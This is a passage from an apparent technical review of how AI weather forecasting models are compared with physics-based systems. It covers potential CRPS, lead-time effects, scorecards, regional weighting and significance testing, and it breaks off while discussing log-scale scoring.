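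Smoothness probably does not fully explain GraphCast's changing lead. Brenowitz and colleagues' main comparison used upper-air variables in 2018, with ERA5 as the reference, while Gneiting and colleagues used surface variables in 2020 and ECMWF's analysis. Computing both scores on the same forecasts would separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

The calculation also illustrates the main objection to lagged ensembles. The realistic model's lagged ensemble scores 1.45, better than the 1.60 of an ideal five-day ensemble, because some of its members have lead times of only three or four days. Gneiting and colleagues criticise the method because this advantage made the lagged ensemble of HRES look much better than the real IFS ensemble. Brenowitz and colleagues accept that the advantage is artificial, but they designed the method to compare models with each other, and all the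 models get the same treatment. They found that the CRPS of the lagged ensemble rose and fell from day to day with that of the IFS ensemble. They also warn that the spread of a lagged ensemble need not match its error, since the more recent members are more accurate.

### Fitting on the test data

The potential CRPS has a different weakness, which is that the conversion is fitted to the same outcomes used to score it. In the four-case example, it turned two forecasts into certainties that were exactly right, which no forecaster could have done in advance. The effect is much smaller with 730 cases, but the potential CRPS is still a lower bound on what the same conversion would score if fitted on other data.

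Walz and colleagues fitted the conversion to HRES forecasts of 850 hPa temperature from 2010 to 2016 and scored it on those from 2017 and 2018.

| Forecast | CRPS at 3 days (°C) | CRPS at 5 days (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES, single value | 0.998 | 1.543 |
| HRES after conversion | 0.736 | 1.122 |
| IFS ensemble | 0.696 | 0.998 |

The conversion closed 87% of the gap between the single run and the ensemble for forecasts three days ahead, and 77% for five days ahead. For daily rainfall at Frankfurt Airport, the converted HRES forecast beat the raw ensemble one and two days ahead. Walz and colleagues attribute this largely to comparing a gridded ensemble with measurements at one station, a mismatch that the conversion corrects.

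For rankings, it matters most whether fitting on the test data helps one model more than another. Biegert and colleagues checked this for Pangu-Weather and HRES by fitting on 2018 and 2019 and scoring 2020, using the version of the potential CRPS for extremes. Both models' scores worsened by similar amounts, and their order mostly stayed the same. But the scores worsened by more than the difference between the models, so a small lead in potential CRPS needs this kind of check. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), which compares rainfall forecasts over Africa, avoids fitting on the test data by using blocked cross-validation, in which the conversion for each block of data is fitted on the other blocks.

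If forecasts are calibrated, the probabilities they gave to values at or below the outcome should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, found that for distributions fitted on past data, these probabilities cluster at simple fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. Step 3 of the procedure produces these fractions when it averages ones and zeros over groups of cases. This clustering hardly affects rankings by CRPS. Smoothing the distributions for a set of wind forecasts changed the average CRPS only from 0.4397 to 0.4395.

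### Potential and delivered skill

A model that is always five degrees too warm can have an excellent potential CRPS. That is reasonable if a weather service will correct the forecasts before issuing them, but someone who uses the raw output gets the five-degree error. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, used both potential and uncorrected CRPS to compare HRRR, a high-resolution physics-based model for the United States, with a version of GraphCast that starts from American analyses. They formed ensembles from the forecasts in neighbouring grid cells and recalibrated them on the test data to get the potential score. The models sometimes ranked differently on the two scores.

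Gneiting and colleagues recommend the potential CRPS for only some contests. They still prefer a score announced in advance when that puts no competitor at a disadvantage.

### Direct comparison of ensembles

Another way to get probabilities from a single-run AI model is to run it many times from slightly altered starting states. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried several kinds of alteration on several models. The choice of model accounted for nearly all the differences in CRPS and in the RMSE of the ensemble mean. The kind of alteration mainly affected the spread at short lead times. This suggests that using different alterations for different models is less of a problem than Brenowitz and colleagues feared, at least when comparing CRPS.

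GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi belong to an earlier generation of models. Evaluators can compare the newer AI ensembles directly with the IFS ensemble, as Wessel and colleagues did. Google's researchers dropped GraphCast's multi-step training when they developed GenCast. Brenowitz and colleagues advise using ordinary ensemble scores for ensemble models, because a lagged ensemble gives single-run models an advantage over systems that produce their own spread.

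A direct comparison scores the forecasts a system delivers, including their faults. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that forecasts from observations without relying on a weather centre's analysis. Extra training to produce an ensemble made the system's ensemble mean 11% more accurate than its single-valued forecast, averaged over variables and lead times. But the ensemble's CRPS was 71% worse than the IFS ensemble's at one day ahead and 9–17% worse at ten days.

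Gneiting and colleagues are much less concerned about AI ensembles gaining an unfair advantage on the CRPS by training on it than about the advantage single-valued models had on RMSE. Their reasons are that the CRPS is strictly proper and that developers of physics-based ensembles are also aiming for the true distribution. This argument is strongest for systems that come close to that distribution. Where forecasts still have the wrong spread, a model trained on the CRPS may keep some advantage in CRPS rankings.

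## How lead time changes the comparison

Every forecast starts with a small error because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. The error grows roughly exponentially for a few days, then levels off once the forecast has little connection with the weather it started from. A 5% advantage in score therefore means something different on day 1 than on day 10, and some systems change rank in between.

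### Growth and ceilings

Dalcher and Kalnay described this growth in 1987 with the equation

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=(\alpha V+S)\left(1-\frac{V}{V_\infty}\right)$$

Here $V$ is the mean squared error at lead time $t$, $\alpha$ is the rate at which chaos amplifies existing errors, $S$ is the error that the model's faults keep adding, and $V_\infty$ is the ceiling on $V$. While $V$ is small, the second bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Near the ceiling, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. *Asymptotic behavior of the forecast-assimilation process with unstable dynamics* (2022) traces the first bracket to a model by Leith and the idea of a ceiling to Lorenz. Dalcher and Kalnay's equation closely fitted ECMWF forecasts out to ten days, according to *Forecast error growth* (2024). *When is logistic error growth a spectral reduction?* (2026) cautions that a good fit to the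 total error does not show how errors of different wavelengths grow.

*Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026) reports the RMSE of HRES forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential in 2020, scored against ERA5. The RMSE was 49 m²/s² at one day, 139 at three days, 308 at five and 805 at ten. It doubled about every 32 hours between days 1 and 3, but only every 3.6 days between days 5 and 10. A forecast of the climatological mean had an RMSE of 823, so HRES was barely better than climatology by day 10.

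HRES's error has a higher upper limit than climatology's, so that does not mean HRES had almost no information left. The limits below are in units of the climatological standard deviation, and the CRPS values assume normal distributions.

| Forecast with no information left | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Climatological mean, as a single value | 1 | 0.80 |
| One full-amplitude run | 1.41 | 1.13 |
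| Climatological ensemble | 1 (for its mean) | 0.564 |

A full-amplitude run varies as much as the weather does. If its correlation with the outcome is $r$, its RMSE is $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, which reaches 1.41 when the correlation falls to zero. HRES's day-10 error corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, assuming its anomalies were as large as the real ones.

In their WeatherBench 2 paper, Rasp and colleagues put the practical limit of mid-latitude forecasts at about 10 days and the intrinsic limit at about 15. They attribute roughly half of the difference to imperfect models and half to imperfect starting states.

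### The growing reward for damping

Multiplying a full-amplitude forecast's anomalies by $r$ gives the lowest RMSE, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The ratio of the damped to the undamped RMSE is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

| Correlation | RMSE, full amplitude | RMSE, damped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 11% |
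| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 19% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 29% |

Damping lowers RMSE very little in the first days of a forecast and much more by the end. In the figures from Pereira and colleagues, GraphCast's RMSE was 10% lower than that of HRES at day 5 and 9% lower at day 10. Damping HRES would lower its error by only about 2% at day 5, compared with 13% at day 10. Most of the day-5 lead must therefore have another source, while damping alone could produce a lead as large as the one at day 10. Damping may not be the cause even then, since the ranking rarely changed when GraphCast's developers blurred both models.

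In the same data, two AI models, PARADIS and Baguan, swap ranks as lead time changes. PARADIS, from Canada's environment ministry, carries features of the weather along paths that it learns during training.

| RMSE, 500 hPa geopotential (m²/s²), 2020 | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIS | **39** | **119** | **272** | 748 |
| GraphCast | 41 | 126 | 276 | 734 |
| FuXi | 43 | 128 | 280 | 634 |
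| Baguan | 43 | 129 | 275 | **628** |
| HRES | 49 | 139 | 308 | 805 |

PARADIS leads through day 5, but Baguan is 16% better at day 10. In 2022, a third AI model, Aurora, overtook PARADIS by day 5. Pereira and colleagues point out that Baguan and Aurora lose more of their activity at long lead times. If PARADIS still has full amplitude at day 10, damping all its anomalies by the same factor would lower its RMSE to about 666 and close two-thirds of the gap to Baguan. A network can also damp short waves more than long ones, which would narrow the gap further.

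A lower RMSE at day 10 shows that a forecast is closer to the outcome on average, but it shows which system has more information about the weather only if the competing forecasts are about equally smooth. One useful check is to compare a smooth AI model with an ensemble mean instead of a single run. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) makes this comparison for GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather. By day 10, all three had a higher RMSE than the IFS ensemble mean, taking the median over 12 quantities.

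At long lead times, the CRPS of any two calibrated ensembles approaches that of climatology, so the gap between them shrinks towards zero. An advantage that persists at these lead times is harder to explain by smoothing, but it may be too small to detect.

### Hours of lead time gained

Developers often convert a model's lead in accuracy into hours gained. On a chart of error against lead time, the percentage lead is the vertical distance between two models' curves, and the hours gained are the horizontal distance. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) reports that a model combining physics and machine learning was as accurate near the ground at 96 hours as the physics-based model was at 70 hours, a gain of 26 hours.

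Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, define the gain $\tau$ at lead time $t$ by

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{new}}(t+\tau)=\text{RMSE}_{\text{baseline}}(t)$$

Suppose a new system's error is 5% lower than that of HRES and grows at the same rate. It must then grow by 5.3% (1/0.95 ≈ 1.053) to reach that of HRES. Between days 1 and 3, the error of HRES grew by 2.2% per hour, so this takes 2.3 hours. Between days 5 and 10, the error grew by an average of 0.8% per hour, so it takes 6.4 hours, close to the six hours that Rasp and colleagues give for WeatherNext 3's improvement of roughly 5%.

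The conversion also works in reverse. If one system is always six hours ahead of another, its error is 12% lower at day 2 but less than 5% lower at day 7. A shrinking percentage lead doesn't necessarily mean the system is losing its advantage.

A tiny difference in error can become a gain of several days in lead time where the error curve is nearly flat. Smith and colleagues compared Nested-EAGLE, an experimental global AI model with a finer grid over the United States, with two other models. Nested-EAGLE comes from the US weather agency NOAA. The other two were GFS, NOAA's physics-based global model, and a similar AI model trained only on GFS data. The table gives the hours gained, measured against observations in the United States.

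| Lead time | Wind at 10 m, over GFS | Wind at 10 m, over the other AI model | Temperature at 2 m, over GFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 1 day | 78 | 54 | 78 |
| 5 days | 48 | 24 | 30 |
| 8 days | 126 | 36 | 12 |
| 9 days | more than 144 | 102 | 12 |

The 84-hour gain at the start means Nested-EAGLE's forecasts three and a half days ahead matched the observations about as well as GFS's starting state did. Nested-EAGLE starts from a regional analysis that is much closer to the observations near the ground. This advantage fades as errors grow, so the hours gained for temperature fall.

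The wind figures rise again after day 5 because the error curves flatten. At nine days, Nested-EAGLE's forecasts ended before their error reached that of GFS, so the table gives only a lower limit. The gain of 102 hours over the other AI model comes from a difference in error that was no longer statistically significant. A claim of "four days gained" at long lead times should therefore include the errors themselves and their uncertainty.

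Because forecasts take time to produce, the lead time gained in verification also differs from what users gain. Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3 did worse than WeatherNext 2 for some variables at a lead time of 6 hours, and occasionally at 12. They argue that the 6-hour result has little practical effect, since global forecasts arrive about seven hours after their nominal start. Conversely, starting WeatherNext 3 every hour instead of every six hours gave users 2–3 hours of extra lead time for rainfall with the same model.

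### Day and night

Error curves can also zigzag with the time of day, independently of error growth. Wessel and colleagues started all their forecasts at 00 UTC, so it was night over most of the world's land at lead times of 24, 48 and 72 hours, and mostly day at 12, 36 and 60 hours. For temperatures above the local 99th percentile, the AI ensembles' advantage over the IFS ensemble fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at 120 hours, but it was consistently larger at the daytime lead times.

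The difference between day and night can be larger than the trend with lead time. At weather stations, WeatherNext 2's advantage in forecasting whether heat records would be broken was 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. Someone who saw only these two results might conclude that its advantage grows with lead time. Wessel and colleagues note that the stable air near the ground at night is known to be hard to model, but this alone does not explain why the AI advantage is larger by day.

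An evaluation that uses only lead times in whole days avoids the zigzag but covers only one time of day at each place. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, for example, compares wind forecasts that all start at 12 UTC and have lead times in multiples of 24 hours. Its results describe the wind around midday in western Europe and before dawn in California. Smith and colleagues started a forecast every 30 hours, so the starting time rotated through 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC and each lead time covered all four times of day. Rasp and colleagues smoothed their station curves for WeatherNext 3 with a 24-hour running average, which makes the trend easier to read but hides any difference between day and night.

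### Tropics and middle latitudes

Forecast errors grow faster in some parts of the world than in others. *Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications for Forecasting* (Keane, Parker and colleagues, 2025) compared daily rainfall forecasts for tropical Africa and Europe. It used the fractions skill score, which compares the share of a neighbourhood forecast to have heavy rain with the share where heavy rain was observed. Forecasts were better for Europe at first, but better for tropical Africa after five to seven days. Three physics-based systems and two AI models, FuXi and GraphCast, all showed this crossover.

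Thunderstorms dominate tropical weather, and their details become unpredictable within hours. Mid-latitude weather depends more on large rotating systems that forecasters can follow for days. At longer lead times, slow changes in the ocean surface and large tropical waves help keep tropical forecasts useful. The crossover's appearance in such different models suggests that it comes from the atmosphere rather than how the models work.

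Keane and colleagues found a similar crossover, at about seven days, in the squared error of 500 hPa wind forecasts from one physics-based system. They divided the error in each region by its upper limit there. Without that division, the crossover could come at a different time or not at all, because the wind varies by different amounts in the two regions.

A global ranking can change with lead time even if neither system's regional advantage does. Suppose system A's mean squared error is 20% lower than system B's in the tropics, B's is 20% lower than A's in the middle latitudes, and the score covers only these two regions. A leads as long as the tropics contribute more than half of the total squared error. If mid-latitude errors overtake tropical ones as lead time grows, B moves ahead.

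### Averages over lead times

When model rankings change greatly with lead time, an average over lead times can show a clear win or a tie, depending on how the evaluator computes it. *FlexCast* (2026) compares the AI model FlexCast with Pangu-Weather and others on normalised RMSE.

| Lead time | Pangu-Weather | FlexCast | FlexCast's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | **0.118** | 0.142 | +20% |
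| 1 day | **0.186** | 0.227 | +22% |
| 4 days | 0.451 | **0.425** | −6% |
| 7 days | 0.696 | **0.563** | −19% |
| 10 days | 0.758 | **0.634** | −16% |

The average of the five errors is 10% lower for FlexCast, because errors at long lead times are larger and count for more in the average. The average of the five percentage differences is almost zero. Without day 10, it favours Pangu-Weather by 4%. None of these averages helps someone who needs a forecast for tomorrow, for which Pangu-Weather is clearly better.

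The range of lead times used in training can also affect how the difference between models changes with lead time. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) compares FastNet with the Met Office's physics-based global model. FastNet had the lower RMSE for nearly all variables and lead times, but the physics-based model was better on 500 hPa geopotential for the first four days. The difference between the models was generally largest at around 48 hours, the longest lead time in FastNet's multi-step training.

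An average over lead times is sometimes a fair summary. ASTRA (Choi and Hong's own AI ensemble) and GenCast each had a 7.1% lower CRPS than the IFS ensemble, averaged over five upper-air variables and days 1 to 10. Over a wider set of variables, the median improvement in the RMSE of the ensemble mean was 10.3% for ASTRA and 9.6% for GenCast at day 3, and 2.1% and 2.3% at day 10. Their order changes, but the differences between them are too small to matter to most users.

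## Choice of variables, regions and ways of counting wins

An evaluator can average a variable's errors over lead times directly because they share a unit, but must put temperature errors in degrees and wind errors in metres per second on a common scale before combining them.

### Averages over different variables

Suppose system A has an RMSE of 1.8°C for temperature and 3.3 m/s for wind, while system B has 2.0°C and 3.0 m/s. A's error is 10% lower than B's for temperature and 10% higher for wind, so the winner depends on how the evaluator combines the two errors.

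| Average of the two errors | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers, temperature in °C | 2.55 | **2.50** |
| Raw numbers, temperature in °F | **3.27** | 3.30 |
| Each divided by its overall standard deviation (15°C, 6 m/s) | 0.335 | **0.317** |
| Each divided by the standard deviation of day-to-day changes (3°C, 6 m/s) | **0.575** | 0.583 |

Few evaluators would average the raw numbers, but dividing by either standard deviation is reasonable. Temperature varies greatly between places and seasons but much less from one day to the next. Dividing by the overall standard deviation therefore makes temperature errors so small that wind errors determine the result.

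A geometric mean (here, the square root of the product of the two errors) gives the same ranking whatever the units or divisors. By this measure, A is ahead by 0.5%. But a 10% reduction in temperature error still counts as much as a 10% reduction in wind error, and the two are not equally valuable to everyone.

Developers face the same choice when they train a model on many variables at once. The training loss in *GraphCast* divides each squared error by the variance of that variable's six-hour changes, then multiplies it by a weight. Temperature at 2 metres has a weight of 1, while sea-level pressure, rain and each wind component at 10 metres have 0.1. For the upper-air variables, the weight is proportional to pressure, so levels from about 20 km upwards (50 hPa or less) get only 0.66% of the total weight.

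### Places with large variability

Even for a single variable, places where forecasts are more uncertain count more in the average score. If the uncertainty of a forecast doubles, its expected CRPS doubles and its expected squared error quadruples. For example, if the standard deviation of the possible temperatures is 0.5 degrees between 20°S and 20°N and 1.5 degrees elsewhere, the tropical belt contributes only 15% of the average CRPS and 5% of the mean squared error, although it covers 34% of the area.

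*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) shows how this can distort a ranking, using two normally distributed outcomes with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. In a version of that example, system C forecasts the right spread at the calm place and 1.5 times the right spread at the variable one. System D forecasts twice the right spread at the calm place and the right spread at the variable one.

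| System | Average CRPS | Average scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.324 | **0.511** |
| D | **0.315** | 0.553 |

D wins on the CRPS although its mistake is larger in relative terms, because the calm place contributes so little. The scaled CRPS, which Bolin and Wallin propose as an alternative, ranks C first. In the version where lower is better, it is

$$\text{SCRPS}(F,y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|}+\frac12\log\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

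As before, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term divides the average distance from the outcome by the distance expected under the forecast, so a two-degree miss is penalised less if the forecast was uncertain. The second term penalises wide forecasts, and the full score is proper.

A small error in the centre or spread now carries the same penalty everywhere if it is the same fraction of the true standard deviation. Bolin and Wallin call this property local scale invariance, and prove that the logarithmic score has it too. They did not require a score to give perfect forecasts the same value at every scale, because a score that did so would ignore sharpness.

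Changing the unit adds a constant to the scaled CRPS, so systems can be compared by differences in score but not by percentages. The score is also undefined when all ensemble members are equal, for example when they all forecast a dry day.

Sometimes the extra weight on places with more variable outcomes is desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease cases in counties of different sizes, where a scale-invariant score would give each person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one. Evaluators can report both scores to see whether the weighting matters. Wessel and colleagues did this for land temperature and found similar improvements on both scores in 72-hour forecasts, so the AI ensembles' lead did not come only from places with very uncertain weather.

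### Better on temperature, worse on wind

A system can be clearly better than another for one variable and clearly worse for a different one. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble over land, excluding Antarctica, in 2022. With ERA5 as the reference, all four had a lower CRPS than the IFS ensemble for 2-metre temperature in 48-hour forecasts. But two had a much higher CRPS for 10-metre wind speed. It was 19.5% higher for ArchesWeatherGen, which adds a generative stage to a single-valued model, and 18.6% higher for U-Cast, a network trained first on absolute error and then briefly on the fair CRPS.

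In an equal-weight average of the two percentages, ArchesWeatherGen would need a 19.5% lead on temperature to tie with the IFS ensemble. That average would be of little use to a health service preparing for heat or a wind farm operator, because each needs only one of the two results. Both systems beat the IFS ensemble on scores for record winds, so the split between temperature and wind does not extend to every wind forecast. The ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES on the potential CRPS also depends on the variable.

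### Scorecards that count wins

Counting wins avoids having to combine errors measured in different units. A scorecard has one cell for each combination of variable, level and lead time, and the system with the lower error wins the cell. The scorecard in *GraphCast* has 1,380 cells for forecasts in 2018, covering five upper-air variables at 13 pressure levels and four surface variables, each at 20 lead times. GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES in 90.3% of the cells.

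The share of statistically significant wins rises sharply without the highest levels.

| Cells counted | Number | GraphCast significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,380 | 89.9% |
| Without 50 hPa | 1,280 | 96.9% |
| Without 50 and 100 hPa | 1,180 | 99.7% |

The first two rows each amount to about 1,240 wins, so GraphCast won almost none of the 100 cells at 50 hPa. It won roughly 64 of the 100 cells at 100 hPa and all but three or four of the rest. Its developers think the low training weight of the highest levels may have contributed, but say they don't understand the cause well.

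Someone who needs forecasts near the ground can ignore the result at 50 hPa. But any developer could raise a share of wins by dropping unfavourable cells after seeing the results, so it matters that *GraphCast* reports all three figures. The full scorecard also involves a choice of levels. GraphCast forecasts 37, nine of them at 50 hPa or higher in the atmosphere. If the scorecard had included all 37 and GraphCast had lost every cell at those nine, it could have won at most 76% of the cells.

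In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) report that the model has a significantly lower CRPS than the IFS ensemble in 97.4% of 1,320 scorecard cells, which cover 44 combinations of variable and level at 30 lead times. They compared only eight levels, all in the lower atmosphere, because the public archive has the full IFS ensemble only at those levels. They also left rain out of the main results because they did not trust ERA5's rainfall data. The rise from GraphCast's 90% to GenCast's 97% doesn't measure progress between the two models, because their scorecards differ in levels, baseline and score.

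The long range of lead times also raised GenCast's total. GenCast won 99.8% of the cells beyond 36 hours, which implies that it won about 100 of the 132 cells up to 36 hours, or three quarters. These early cells are only a tenth of the scorecard, so they hardly affect the total. The result also depends on the score used. On the RMSE of the ensemble mean, Price and colleagues found GenCast significantly better in only 82% of the cells.

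A count also does not measure the size of each win. A system that wins 90% of the cells by 0.5% and loses the other 10% by 20% has an error about 1.6% higher on average.

Results in neighbouring cells are not independent. The difference in geopotential between two pressure levels depends on the temperature of the air between them, so a better temperature forecast tends to win cells for both variables at several levels. Most of the error at day 5 has grown from the error at day 4.5. A system that places one large pressure pattern better can therefore win dozens of cells. If all 1,380 margins had the same uncertainty and a pairwise correlation of 0.2, their average would be as uncertain as the average of five independent margins.

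*GraphCast* omits the north–south wind at 10 metres from its comparison with Pangu-Weather because it is "highly correlated" with the east–west wind, but counts both in its scorecard against HRES.

### Regions and weights

A global average can hide places where the overall winner does worse. GenCast's operational version beat the IFS ensemble on average when forecasting land temperature three days ahead, but maps by Wessel and colleagues show that it did worse in parts of Central Africa and South America and towards the poles. WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble almost everywhere, but not in part of western Central Africa. Both systems improved on the IFS ensemble most over mountains.

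*SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) provides software that computes RMSE separately for 231 countries and territories, 23 world regions, four income groups, and land and water. Masi and Balestriero object that the usual regions are rectangles that include ocean and miss large inhabited areas, among them parts of East Africa and the island of New Guinea. They applied the software to 2020 forecasts of 850 hPa temperature and 500 hPa geopotential from six AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Each model's errors differed among countries and territories, among regions, among income groups, and between land and water.

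Masi and Balestriero measure fairness by the largest difference in RMSE between any two groups and by the variance across groups, with zero as the ideal. These measures are hard to interpret because the weather varies more in some countries than in others. An RMSE of 2 degrees is good where temperatures vary by 8 degrees around the seasonal average, but useless where they vary by 1 degree. A developer could also make a model look fairer by adding errors in the region that is easiest to forecast. Comparing two models within the same country, which the software also allows, avoids this problem.

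It can also be reasonable to weight regions by something other than area. Oceans cover 71% of the Earth. If system A's error is 3% lower than system B's over the oceans and 5% higher over land, A's global average error is about 0.7% lower, provided that errors are equally large over both. Yet nearly everyone who uses the forecast on land would be better off with B. Weighting by population or by the value of exposed property would rank B first. Such weights keep the average CRPS proper if the evaluator fixes them without looking at the outcomes.

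No single set of weights suits everyone. A shipping company needs accurate forecasts over the oceans, an electricity trader needs them at wind farms, and an airline needs them for winds 10 km up. Two users in the same city can also need different things. Price and colleagues describe a standard decision model in which a user should prepare for an event whenever its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. A user for whom that ratio is 0.05 needs to distinguish a 3% chance from a 7% chance, while a user with a ratio of 0.5 should not prepare in either case.

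Equal-area weights are a reasonable default for a public benchmark because they don't favour any of these users, but they are a poor basis for choosing a forecast for a particular purpose. Publishing the scores for each grid cell lets users apply their own weights. A ranking that holds under several plausible weightings is more trustworthy than one that holds only under equal-area weights.

### Skill from pooled climates

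Pooling different places into the baseline of a skill score can make a forecast look skillful when it only repeats the local climatology. Suppose temperatures at two places are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, averaging −10°C at one and 25°C at the other. A forecaster who issues only the local climatology has an expected CRPS of 1.69 degrees. If the baseline is the combined distribution of temperatures at both places, its expected CRPS is 9.6 degrees. The forecaster's skill score is then 82%, all of it due to the difference in average temperature between the two places.

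Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that many common scores implicitly assume that an event is about equally frequent in all the samples. When the frequency varies, forecasts can get credit for differences in climate between places. Mixing seasons has the same effect, since a baseline that combines January with July is easy to beat.

A pooled baseline cannot reverse the order of two systems scored on the same cases, because it divides both scores by the same number. However, it makes their skills look more alike. In the example, local climatology has a skill of 82% against the pooled baseline, and a forecaster with half its CRPS would have 91%. Measured against local climatology instead, the two skills would be zero and 50%. Comparing skills from different regions, variables or papers is riskier than comparing systems on the same cases.

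Gneiting and colleagues compared forecasts with two baselines. The first, which they call a rather weak competitor, was the distribution of outcomes in each grid cell over the whole year. The second was an ERA5 climatology that varies with the season. Against this stronger baseline, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES reached the limit of their skill at about ten days for 2-metre temperature and 10-metre wind, but still had some skill for sea-level pressure.

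### Significance tests

A system can also lead by chance, because forecast quality varies so much from day to day. Geer (2016), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, calculates that with 60 forecasts, a change in five-day forecast quality must exceed 1% to be significant at the 95% level. Many useful improvements to weather models are smaller than 0.5%. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a change of 0.5% would take about 240 forecasts.

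These calculations become too optimistic if successive forecasts are not independent. A weather pattern that favours one system today often favours it tomorrow. Suppose A's daily CRPS is on average 0.015 lower than B's over a year, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the days were independent, the lead would be 2.9 standard errors and clearly significant. If each day's difference has a correlation of 0.6 with the next day's, and the correlation fades at a constant rate, the effective sample size is

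$$n_{\text{eff}}=365\times\frac{1-0.6}{1+0.6}\approx 91$$

The standard error then doubles, the lead is only 1.4 standard errors, and chance could easily explain it.

*GraphCast* corrects for this with a somewhat more complex model of the correlation. The 730 forecasts from 2018 were equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones, depending on the variable, level and lead time. The reduction was generally largest at short lead times and high in the atmosphere.

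The Diebold–Mariano test makes a similar correction without assuming a particular pattern of correlation. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two systems' average scores on date $t$, $\bar d$ its mean over $T$ dates, and $\hat\gamma_k$ the covariance between differences $k$ days apart. The test statistic is

$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/T}},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{k}{L+1}\right)\hat\gamma_k$$

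If the systems are equally good, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. Wessel and colleagues set $L$ to the lead time in days plus three, to account for overlapping forecast periods and persistent weather. They rejected equal performance on overall land temperature for every model they compared with the IFS ensemble, at every lead time.

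Gneiting and colleagues used a permutation test instead. If two systems are equally good, swapping their names should make no systematic difference. For a lead time of $k$ days and two forecasts a day, they cut the year's series of score differences into blocks of $2k$ forecasts. They then recomputed the average difference 1,000 times, giving each block a random sign each time. The observed average is significant if it is more extreme than nearly all the random ones. Keeping each block together preserves the correlation within it, but leaves only about 73 blocks at a lead time of five days and 37 at ten.

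This test, run in each of 29,040 grid cells, supported the order GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, HRES for pressure and wind. For temperature, the differences between HRES and the AI models were not significant in very many cells.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. The slides *The difficulty of verifying small improvements in forecast quality* (2017) show that four independent tests at the 95% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one. Among 1,380 tests of equally good systems, about 69 would be significant by chance. GraphCast's 1,240 wins are far too many to explain this way, but the result of any single test is less certain. For geopotential at 100 hPa, GraphCast was significantly better at 12 hours, HRES at two days, and GraphCast again at ten days.

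Wessel and colleagues ran several hundred tests on extremes and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit such false alarms. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than $0.05\,k/m$, where $k$ is its place in the order. That result and all those before it count as significant. Under suitable conditions, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results is then at most 5%.

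A statistically significant difference can be small, and a narrow confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that the test measures. Wessel and colleagues give a 90% interval of 24–25% for WeatherNext 2's 25% lead over the IFS ensemble. They obtained it by repeatedly resampling five-day blocks from 2022, so it does not account for how the lead might change in a year with different weather, such as a strong El Niño.

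## Transforming or adding up quantities before scoring

Suppose a forecaster predicts 2,000 cases of a disease in one region, where 1,000 occur, and 20 in another, where 10 occur. Both forecasts are double the actual count, but the errors are 1,000 and 10 cases, so the first region accounts for 99% of the average absolute error and 99.99% of the mean squared error. The CRPS of a probability forecast has the same imbalance because it is also measured in cases.

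A second forecaster who predicts 2,050 and 10 cases is exactly right in the small region and barely worse than the first in the large one, but still has a higher average absolute error, 525 compared with 505.

### Taking logarithms first

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking logarithms of both forecasts and outcomes before computing the score. For a single-valued forecast $\hat y$ and an outcome $y$, the absolute error becomes

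$$|\log\hat y-\log y|=\left|\log\frac{\hat y}{y}\right|$$

The error on the log scale depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome. With natural logarithms, a forecast that is twice too high has an error of 0.69 in either region, and the rival now has the lower score, 0.36 against 0.69. Small errors on this scale are close to the relative error, so a forecast 10% too high has an error of 0.095. For a probability forecast, the evaluator takes the logarithm of every member or quantile and then computes the CRPS as usual.

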